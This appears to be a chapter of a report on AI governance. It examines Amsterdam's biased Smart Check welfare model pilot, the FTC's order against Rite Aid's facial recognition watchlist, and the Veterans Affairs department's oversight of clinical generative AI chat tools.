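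The training data probably explain much of the excess. Suppose the model learned from cases of which half were worth investigating, and gives a new applicant a score of 0.56. In the training data, that score means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applicants are worth investigating, the starting odds are 7 to 93 (about 0.075 to 1) instead of even:

1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096

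Odds of 0.096 to 1 are a probability of about 9%. If nothing else differed between the two populations, the model would be sending people to investigators on a 9% chance while showing a score of 56%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias.

The accounts differ on how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier performance on different applicants.

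### How much of the gap could be chance

The precision of a bias test depends on the number of people wrongly flagged in each group, which can be small even in a pilot of 1,600. The table assumes 800 men and 800 women and an observed gap of about 22%, with the model wrongly flagging 5%, 10% or 20% of the men. The third column gives a 95% range for the true gap. The last column shows how often chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model treated men and women alike.

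| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Women's true risk compared with men's | How often by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (5%) | 49 | 18% lower to 84% higher | 33% |
| 80 (10%) | 98 | 7% lower to 62% higher | 15% |
| 160 (20%) | 195 | 1% to 47% higher | 4% |

In the first two rows, the gap could easily be due to chance. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and were wrong about more than half of them, so they wrongly flagged roughly 4% of people. The model flagged more people, but unless it flagged several times as many, the true figure is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

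The reversal is somewhat harder to dismiss. In the earlier test, women were about 12% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged, which is just outside the range in the 10% row. That test also had a margin of error, so this is suggestive at best. If the reversal was real, the applicants or the investigators' judgements may have changed since 2022.

Differences by nationality are harder still to test because the groups are unequal in size. If 400 of the 1,600 applicants lacked Dutch nationality and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, chance alone could produce a gap between the two groups of up to about 3.4 percentage points in either direction, a third of the rate itself. The combinations that worried de Zwart involve even fewer people. Among 200 migrant women, a 10% rate would usually produce between 12 and 28 wrongful flags.

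The finding that the model was no better than caseworkers is firmer, though not exact. If the model flagged 160 people and half were true cases, its measured precision could be off by about eight percentage points either way. The pilot could have missed a small improvement, but it would probably have detected a rise in precision from 50% to 60%.

De Koning said afterwards that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, and the pilot's results support him. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months of testing, which matches a sample-size calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 12.2%, the city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times the size of the pilot. At the same pace, that would have taken roughly a year. During that year, though, real applicants would have faced investigations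 prompted by a model that was no better than the staff it was meant to replace.

A committee can do this calculation before a pilot starts. It should decide the smallest gap it would consider unacceptable, work out how many people it needs in each group to detect a gap of that size, and check whether the pilot will include that many. If it won't, more silent testing is the safer way to collect the cases.

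### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Testing whether a model is biased against a group requires knowing who belongs to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that bias testing often requires these data. It adds that changing training data to reduce bias may conflict with the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. Reweighting seems less open to that objection than editing people's labels, because it leaves each record unchanged.

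Nationality is not a special category, although it can suggest someone's ethnic origin. Amsterdam's main tests for ethnic bias compared applicants by nationality, as Dutch or non-Dutch and as Western or non-Western. These tests could miss a bias against Dutch citizens whose parents came from Suriname, for example, because such people would count as Dutch and Western.

Privacy law also limits what outsiders can check. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the GDPR barred the city from sharing data on how the model had scored individual applicants. The journalists therefore wrote the tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. This method protects applicants, but the auditor has to trust the organisation it is auditing. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data,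 and some of its new totals differed slightly from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

Until July 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gave only providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems a legal basis for using special-category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, extends this legal basis to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. One stated reason is that a deployer's own actions can also cause bias, and the amendment's examples include risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences.

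The new Article 4a allows such use only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use, and security is up to date, including pseudonyms in place of identities.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
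- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for limits of this kind in January, according to the National Law Review. The fourth condition makes it hard to give an outside auditor a copy of the data, so Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists could become a common model. The fifth may complicate regular bias audits, because a committee that wants to repeat a test every year will have to plan its retention period carefully or collect the data again. Article 4a makes it harder for an organisation that doesn't want to look for bias to blame the AI Act, but it doesn't require the organisation to test.

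### What deployers of high-risk systems will have to do

Under the AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk, and Smart Check would almost certainly have counted as one. A city that builds and uses its own system is both provider and deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. The Act also covers pilots, because its exemption for research and testing doesn't apply to tests in real-world conditions.

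Article 26 sets out most of a deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must also keep them relevant and representative for the system's purpose, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

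Public bodies must also register their use of the system and, before first using it, assess its effects on fundamental rights and notify the authority that supervises the market. The 2026 amendment lets them refer to their data-protection assessment instead of repeating the analysis. Amsterdam did both kinds of assessment years before it had to, and neither prevented the problems in the pilot. An assessment can identify the risk of bias, but finding out whether a system is biased requires measurement.

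These requirements do not apply yet. The amendment moved the start date for systems like Smart Check from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use by the new start date into line, unless they change the design significantly before the 2030 deadline. A city could therefore launch a similar model in November 2027 and have almost three years to meet the requirements. The GDPR and laws against discrimination apply throughout.

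### Did oversight work?

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later explained that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The pilot was too small to prove a bias of that size between men and women, but stopping it was justified without that proof, because the model was no better than caseworkers and flagged more people, so it had no benefit to outweigh the risk.

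On one reading, oversight worked. The city decided in advance to test whether the model was unbiased and whether it beat caseworkers. It measured both, and an official with the authority to stop the project ended it before the model went into routine use, although the team wanted to continue and the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 paid to Deloitte. Many organisations never run such tests. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

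Critics reply that the city should not have begun. The Participation Council had predicted this kind of failure and had asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. De Zwart would have objected even if every test had gone well, because he doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do. Amnesty International (2023) argues that it is practically impossible to develop such systems without bias. Better safeguards may not win over the people affected, either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

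The critics' claim that the money was wasted from the start is less convincing. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year had been real, the project would have paid for itself in about three months, and only testing could show whether they were. But the city could have learned most of this for less money, and without investigating anyone, by running the corrected model on new applications and not acting on the results. The critics' objection about legitimacy is stronger, because no bias test can settle it. It needed a political decision in 2021 or 2022, but the elected council heard about the project only as the pilot was about to start.

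Weerts takes a position between the two. She thinks such systems could be acceptable in some cases if an organisation does the work properly, but that this costs so much that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud. De Zwart suggests using the same skills instead to build a model that finds people who are entitled to benefits and haven't applied.

Stopping Smart Check also did not address the bias the city had found in its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that the city went back to a process with its own biases. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

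## Rite Aid's facial recognition: testing, privacy, security and legal duties in one order

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain with thousands of stores, used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters for more than seven years. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, it never measured how often the system was wrong, whereas Amsterdam measured its model's errors and stopped using it in the year it went live. The FTC filed its complaint on 19 December 2023, along with a settlement that Rite Aid had already signed. The resulting order covers testing, privacy, security and legal duties, so it is a good basis for working out which part of an organisation should handle each.

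### The watchlist and the alerts

Rite Aid used the system from about October 2012 to July 2020, mostly in and around large cities. According to the FTC (2023), Rite Aid and its vendors built a watchlist of people the company suspected of crimes in its stores or the police were looking for. The pictures came mainly from security cameras and employees' phones. Rite Aid told store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.

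Cameras photographed everyone who came in, and software compared each face with the watchlist. If a match's confidence score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, staff received an alert with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alert usually left out the score, so staff couldn't tell a strong match from a marginal one. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and told employees not to reveal it.

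A long watchlist produces more false alerts, because every customer has more faces to be mistaken for. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of different people in a million. A store with 1,000 visitors a day and a list of 20,000 people would get:

1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 20 false alerts a day

With a local list of 200 people, the same software would give one false alert every five days. Rite Aid's stores evidently shared entries across the country. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the store that had listed the person.

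### The FTC's allegations and Rite Aid's reply

Rite Aid used two vendors in succession. The complaint alleges that it asked neither for evidence of accuracy. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure the rate of false alerts. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

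Rite Aid had sensible rules for the pictures, such as even lighting and no glasses, but regularly ignored them. One employee told a vendor that most of the cameras' images were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night. A single picture could cause errors across the country. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added one that set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the system's total in that period. Over 99% of those alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and it was always "bad match".

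Rite Aid's policy was to record the outcome of every alert, but staff failed to do so for about two thirds of them. As with the missing data in New York's hiring audits, a gap that large means the true error rate could fall anywhere in a wide range. If staff record outcomes for 300 of 900 alerts and 60 of those are false matches, the share of false matches among all 900 could be anywhere from 7% to 73%.

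Human review did not make up for this. Staff were supposed to call out the person's name before asking anyone to leave, but most entries had no name. When an alert's instructions were only to observe a customer or offer help, staff recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another, they called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

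The system was also much more common in some communities. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system:

(60 ÷ 20) ÷ (40 ÷ 80) = 6

The evidence that the software made more mistakes with some groups is weaker. The FTC said in its press release that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities. The evidence in its complaint is that alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and that low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. The FTC's claim is a reasonable inference from this evidence, but the evidence doesn't include a count of errors by race, which would have required records Rite Aid didn't keep.

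Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. It described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using it before the FTC's investigation began. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. The complaint's figures suggest the system ran in between 200 and 300 of Rite Aid's thousands of stores, so "limited" is partly fair, but "pilot" is harder to accept for a system used for more than seven years. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid stopped only when it learned that press coverage was imminent, which could be true even if the investigation began later. Rite Aid's statement did not mention any test of accuracy.

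### What the order requires

The FTC issued its order on 5 March 2024, after two courts had approved the settlement. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. Most of the other provisions last 20 years. They apply to other biometric security systems, such as voice recognition, and would apply to facial recognition once the ban ended.

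Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the pictures and videos, and any models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell companies that had received this material to delete it.

Before using a new system, and every 12 months afterwards, Rite Aid must assess in writing how errors could harm customers. The assessment covers 12 subjects, including the training data, as well as the location of the stores and whether customers can avoid the system and still shop there, neither of which a laboratory test could assess.

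Rite Aid must test the system before launch and at least every 12 months, under conditions close to those in its stores, including the role of staff. Testers must check matches against other evidence, such as identity documents, and measure how errors vary by race, sex, age and disability. They must also look for the causes of errors, which New York's hiring law doesn't require.

Everyone whose biometric data Rite Aid uses in a test must consent. This seems to rule out a silent evaluation on ordinary shoppers, so the company would need many volunteers. If 300 volunteers walk past the cameras without a false alert, the true rate of false alerts could still be about 1%, or ten a day in a store with 1,000 daily visitors. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 volunteers without a false alert, and about 3,000 more for each group the company wants to check separately.

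Staff must keep daily records of whether each alert was wrong and what they did about it. At least once a month, Rite Aid must review the watchlist and remove any picture linked to two or more errors. This would probably have removed the Bronx picture if staff had recorded the errors. But a monthly review could be too slow, since another picture set off over 900 alerts in five days. Automatically suspending a picture after its second error would be safer.

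**Shutdown.** Rite Aid must not launch a system, or must stop using it, if either of two conditions applies:

- It lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate.
- It has reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm or discrimination, and changes to its programme don't "substantially and timely" eliminate the risk.

The first condition puts the burden of proof on the company. A lack of good evidence is enough to stop the system, even if no critic has shown that it fails. On the FTC's account, Rite Aid could not have met this condition at any point from 2012 to 2020.

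The order sets no numerical limits, however. It defines outputs to include matches and alerts, so the natural measure is precision, the share of alerts that are correct. A system that correctly passes over 999 of 1,000 visitors and wrongly flags the other is 99.9% accurate across all visitors, but its only alert is wrong. A company would have to set its own minimum precision and maximum number of wrongful stops before launch.

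Rite Aid must post signs about any facial recognition system it uses. It must also tell people when it adds them to a watchlist, and when it acts on a match in a way that could harm them, unless safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevent this. It has seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to say whether the match was wrong. Complaints may reveal errors that staff missed. The company must also set a deletion date for each type of biometric data, normally within five years, and consider whether older pictures cause more errors.

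**Security.** The FTC imposed a data-security order on Rite Aid in 2010, and the complaint alleges that the company broke it. Since 2017, Rite Aid had shared personal information with more than 420 vendors and often assessed their security by phone or in meetings without keeping proper records. An outside assessor warned the company by January 2020 that it was not consistently rechecking vendors. A second assessor reported the same problem two years later.

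The new order requires a search for security weaknesses every four months and a simulated attack every year. An independent, FTC-approved assessor must review the security programme every two years and may not rely mainly on management's assurances. The order does not require an outside assessor for accuracy or bias, so Rite Aid could test for those itself, with much less independence than US bank supervisors wanted from "effective challenge".

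The board receives reports on both programmes at least once a year. The FTC's final version also requires the chief executive, Jeffrey Stein, to certify compliance each year.

### Who would do each job

The order requires Rite Aid to put qualified employees in charge of the two programmes but otherwise lets the company decide how to divide the work. The table shows one sensible division. The business owner in the table is the head of store security, who wants the system and runs it.

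| Duty | When | Who leads | Who else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | before launch, then yearly | oversight committee | privacy, legal, business owner |
| Accuracy and bias tests | before launch, then yearly | oversight committee | privacy, for volunteers' consent |
| Grounds for adding a person | every entry | business owner | legal |
| Removing bad pictures | at least monthly | business owner | oversight committee, to check a sample |
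| Staff training | yearly | business owner | oversight committee |
| Notices and deletion dates | before launch | privacy | legal, security |
| Complaints | 7 days, then 30 | privacy | business owner, oversight committee |
| Data security and vendor checks | continuing | security | legal |
| Certification to the FTC | yearly | chief executive | legal |

Approval from one of these functions doesn't mean the system would pass another's review. Suppose a retailer encrypts its watchlist, limits access to it, has a lawful reason for every entry and deletes pictures on time. Security, privacy and legal staff could all approve the system, and it could still flag the wrong people because the pictures are too dark. An accurate system could also have a badly protected watchlist, and a leak would expose thousands of people as suspected thieves.

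Rite Aid's own policies for vetting vendors, as the complaint describes them, did not include a test of accuracy. From 2016, its chief information security officer was supposed to evaluate new vendors' technology and review their contracts. A 2019 policy required the information security division to approve many contracts, and in 2023 the legal department took charge of the contracting process. Rite Aid could have followed all of these steps and still accused innocent customers.

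The teams' duties can also conflict. Privacy staff want to delete data that the committee needs to repeat a bias test, and EU limits on sensitive data make this problem worse. The teams should settle this before launch, perhaps by keeping a small, separate test set from people who consent.

Security, privacy, legal and the committee should each be able to block a launch over issues in their own area, and none should approve on another's behalf. Vetoes can stall a project for months, so each function should have to decide by a deadline and give its reasons in writing. Stopping a live system should be easier than starting one. Any of the four, or the business owner, could pause the system, but only the committee could restart it, after the function that raised the problem agrees the problem is fixed.

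Different incidents need different responses. If a guard searches a customer because of a false match, the guard should record the error and the store should tell the business owner and the committee that day. The business owner then removes the picture, the committee looks for similar errors and decides whether to pause the system, and privacy staff answer any complaint. Lawyers preserve the records and assess the company's liability.

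If someone steals the watchlist from a vendor, the security team leads the response instead. The order gives the vendor 72 hours to tell Rite Aid. Lawyers then work out which authorities the company must notify. If the breach affects 500 or more people, Rite Aid must also report it to the FTC within ten days of notifying another US government body. The order sets no such deadline for telling the FTC about false accusations, so a company that relies on its data-breach procedure may never tell senior managers about them.

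### What vendor contracts must allow

A disclaimer like the first vendor's may determine whether the buyer can recover its losses from the seller, but it doesn't protect the buyer from regulators. The FTC brought its case against Rite Aid alone. US banks likewise remain responsible for validating models they buy.

The order requires contracts that make vendors follow Rite Aid's monitoring programme and supply everything it needs for the yearly assessment. Vendors must also agree to protect personal data and report breaches. A committee would want several more terms:

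- permission to test the product and show the results to auditors and regulators
- confidence scores in every alert, and records the buyer can export
- notice before the vendor changes the software or the threshold
- deletion of the buyer's pictures and of anything the vendor trained on them
- the right to pause the system without a penalty

The last term matters because a company that must keep paying for a system it has switched off has a reason to switch it back on too soon. Vendors may resist some of these terms, especially outside testing. If a vendor refuses to let the buyer measure false matches, the buyer can't meet the order's first condition for using the system and should choose another vendor.

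### Should lawyers keep bias audits confidential?

In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Some companies therefore have their lawyers commission bias audits, hoping to keep the results out of court. The best argument for this is that a company may not look for bias at all if the findings could become evidence against it. But as with hiring audits, the results may never reach the people who could fix the system. A company could also publish only its favorable audits and hide the rest.

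The order directly addresses privilege only for security assessments. Rite Aid may withhold material from the outside assessor if it has a reasonable claim of privilege, but the assessor may not cite privilege to withhold documents from the FTC.

The order has no matching clause for accuracy and bias tests. But Rite Aid must document them, report to the board, keep the underlying material for five years and produce records within 14 days if the FTC asks. Rite Aid would probably find it hard to argue that a test done for those purposes was confidential legal advice. Privilege also generally covers what a client and lawyer tell each other, not the underlying facts, so sending an error count to a lawyer doesn't make the count privileged.

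It seems best to separate testing from legal analysis. The committee would run routine tests, share the results with everyone who has to act on them, and record the repairs. The lawyers would write a privileged opinion on what the results mean for the company's liability. People who sue the company could then obtain the test results, but a company that can't show its tests will struggle to prove that it found a problem and fixed it.

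### What happened afterwards

Rite Aid entered bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the complaint. It emerged as a private company in September 2024 and filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Its last 89 stores closed that autumn (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). CVS, a rival chain, took over prescription files from 626 pharmacies and now runs 63 of the former stores (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

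The stores closed more than three years before the ban would have ended, so Rite Aid never used facial recognition under the order's testing rules. The rules are a useful specification, but this case provides no evidence that they work. The security programme ran only briefly and didn't start well. By 1 August 2024, less than five months after the Commission issued the order, Rite Aid faced a class action over a data breach (*Edwards v Rite Aid complaint*, 2024).

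The FTC meant the case as a warning to others. It had published a policy statement on biometric technology in May 2023, according to Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies*. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) quotes a statement that called the order "a baseline" for a comprehensive algorithmic fairness programme.

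The Commission has since abandoned much of the fairness part. In March 2025, President Trump fired two of the three commissioners who had voted for the case, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. On 7 August 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination". Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that it also changed the obligations in three Biden-era settlements. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Abandons "Disparate Impact" as a Basis for Section 5 Claims* quotes the new policy as applying "in any context".

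Even after this change, the FTC could bring the main charge from the Rite Aid case against another retailer. That charge was that the company had not taken reasonable steps to protect customers from false matches, which can harm people of any race. But the FTC now seems unlikely to demand tests for racial differences as part of a settlement.

The FTC's recent record on privacy and security is mixed. In February 2026, it warned 13 data brokers about a law against giving foreign adversaries access to Americans' sensitive data, including biometric data, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Updates* (2026). But it has withdrawn a policy statement that required health apps to tell customers about data breaches, as CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* reports.

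## The US Department of Veterans Affairs: overseeing generative AI tools

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care and benefits to veterans and has more than 400,000 staff. Its clinicians can use two general-purpose AI chat tools to draft notes and summarise patients' records. In January 2026, the department's inspector general warned that VA's health arm had no formal way to identify or track the risks of these tools. Errors in a summary are harder to count than those in Rite Aid's system, where each face match was either right or wrong. A summary can be right in 40 places and wrong in one, and nobody may notice the mistake until a doctor relies on it.

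### The rules for high-impact AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' own use of AI on 3 April 2025. In the memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster and cut needless bureaucracy, but kept many of the Biden administration's safeguards. The memorandum covers generative AI, unlike the US bank supervisors' 2026 guidance.

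Each large agency had 90 days to convene an AI governance board. The chair must rank at the level of a deputy secretary, and the agency's chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board must include staff responsible for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy and civil rights. Patient safety is not on the list, so a health agency could meet the requirement without including the office that investigates medical errors. Most agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses.

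The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment are among the uses that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. Having a person check the output doesn't automatically exempt a system. For high-impact AI, an agency must:

1. test it before launch, in a way that reflects real use
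2. complete an impact assessment
3. monitor its performance and any harmful effects
4. train and assess the people who operate it
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer the people affected a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk sees the reviewer's comments and signs. A commercial product must be tested even if the vendor won't share its code or data. In that case, the agency can send queries to the product and examine the answers.

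Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or safely stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary.

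### What agencies reported

The combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12% are high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that another 110 fall into categories the memorandum presumes to be high-impact, but that agencies decided they didn't meet the definition. Many of these agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but it could also cover tools that hardly affect the outcome.

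Agencies met the April deadline in different ways, and some missed it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Labor had paused or discontinued uses that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updates. Before the deadline, MeriTalk had reported that the FBI, part of the Justice Department, had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

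Hardly any agency used a waiver, perhaps because it is easier to relabel a system as not high-impact than to defend a waiver every year. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver.

Military Times reported that VA listed 367 AI uses and classed 215 as high-impact. Those 215 are roughly half of the government's high-impact total, so VA has applied the label far more readily than most agencies. By the deadline, VA had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use. It had also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which suggests the deadline had some effect.

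A completed field is still weak evidence that a system was tested well. Some of VA's entries give measured results, while others only describe what the system is for. One tool that fills in forms about veterans' toxic exposures has a reported accuracy of 98.12% and has helped with more than 181,000 forms. If accuracy here means the share of forms that were right, about 3,400 were wrong, and a veteran would want to know whether those errors delayed claims or led VA to refuse them.

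### VA's governance and its chat tools

In October 2025, three months after the deadline for agencies to convene a board, VA's *Building the Future* (2025) called the department's AI governance "nascent". An executive group coordinated AI work, and VA planned to formalise this arrangement through a governance council or something similar. M-25-21 lets agencies use existing bodies, so the executive group may have been enough to comply.

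Two small teams led the work on AI in VA health care: the National AI Institute, which had three staff, and the chief AI officer's team. The teams had no formal governance relationship with each other. Local staff and programme offices could develop or buy AI in consultation with them without needing their formal approval, according to the VA inspector general's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

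Every system did need security clearance. Charles Worthington, then the chief AI officer, told a congressional hearing that AI systems, like any other technology, get an "authority to operate" before they receive veterans' data, according to GovCIO's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities*. That clearance covers security and privacy, not accuracy, and M-25-21 treats it as separate from accepting the risks of AI.

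The two chat tools that staff may use with patient information are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. By October 2025, VA GPT had more than 100,000 users. Based on user feedback, VA's strategy reports that users saved an average of two to three hours a week, but it gives no error rate.

The inspectors examined 135 prompts (instructions for the chat tools) that staff had shared in an internal app. They classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising care and six for other purposes. Staff were therefore using general office tools for clinical work, with prompts that VA did not centrally evaluate. The figures don't show how common clinical use is, because people who share prompts may not be typical users.

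VA did not classify either tool as high-impact. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for checking the output. The inspectors called this comparison flawed because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text, such as a record of a visit.

VA's position has some merit. A clinician reads and edits the draft, so the tool is arguably not the principal basis for any decision. M-25-21 also directs agencies to let officials at the lowest appropriate level manage risk, and a central committee could not approve every prompt from 100,000 people. But VA classes its Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact, even though clinicians are meant to check the notes it drafts too. It is hard to see why those notes need testing and monitoring when notes drafted by VA GPT do not.

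The high-impact label applies to a particular use rather than the whole product, so VA could class clinical notes and summaries as high-impact and leave staff free to draft emails with the same tool. According to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, which may make clinical use easier to overlook. An inventory entry for Copilot Chat as a whole would not show how many doctors use it for notes.

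### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 15 January ahead of the final report, warned that VA's health arm had no formal mechanism to "identify, track, or resolve" the risks of generative AI. Without one, VA could not detect patterns of error or use them to improve the tools.

The memorandum also found that the teams behind the chat tools had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools for clinical use. VA policy gives the centre and the quality management office operational oversight of patient-safety programmes. The centre's AI lead later told the inspectors that attempts to collaborate had led to only one meeting with the office that runs the AI institute.

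Task & Purpose pointed out that the memorandum was only two pages long and cited no specific case in which a tool had put a patient at risk. This limits what the memorandum proved, but the final report suggests that VA would have had trouble finding such cases even if there were many.

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system the VA shares with the Department of Defense. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

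Suppose a chat tool summarises a long patient record and leaves out a penicillin allergy. A doctor who relies on the summary prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction. The safety manager would probably record a medication error, because the reporting system classifies events by what happened to the patient and has no category for AI. The doctor may not mention the summary, or may not know that a colleague produced it with AI. If similar errors happened at several hospitals, even a shared reporting system would not reveal the pattern.

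The patient-safety centre asked in 2025 to add AI to the system's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. A new category would help only when someone already suspects that AI was involved. VA also has no way to identify records written with AI, so it can't search those records when it discovers a fault. A label recording the tool, its version and the prompt would let investigators trace a known fault to every affected note. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance recommends that hospitals report AI safety events, but hospitals can report only the events they recognise.

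### VA's response

VA responded quickly to the January warning by giving the patient-safety centre a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI in health care. The centre also planned to add an AI category to a forthcoming update of the reporting system, teach staff to report AI-related events, and consider AI as a possible cause when investigating incidents.

The final report of 11 June recommended that VA define which clinical uses of chat tools are allowed and who oversees them, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to those tools, and make AI part of its patient-safety programmes. The head of VA's health arm, John Bartrum, agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. VA promised guidance on testing before use, impact assessments, continuing monitoring and penalties for misuse.

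The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the warning. The inspectors did not recommend suspending clinical use in the meantime, which seems reasonable because they had no evidence of a particular injury. VA could still have taken smaller interim steps, such as testing the most popular prompts and asking clinicians to label AI-written notes.

Bartrum has resigned, and FedScoop reported that John Figueroa took over as acting head. Kimberly McManus is VA's acting chief AI officer, according to GovCIO's *VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*.

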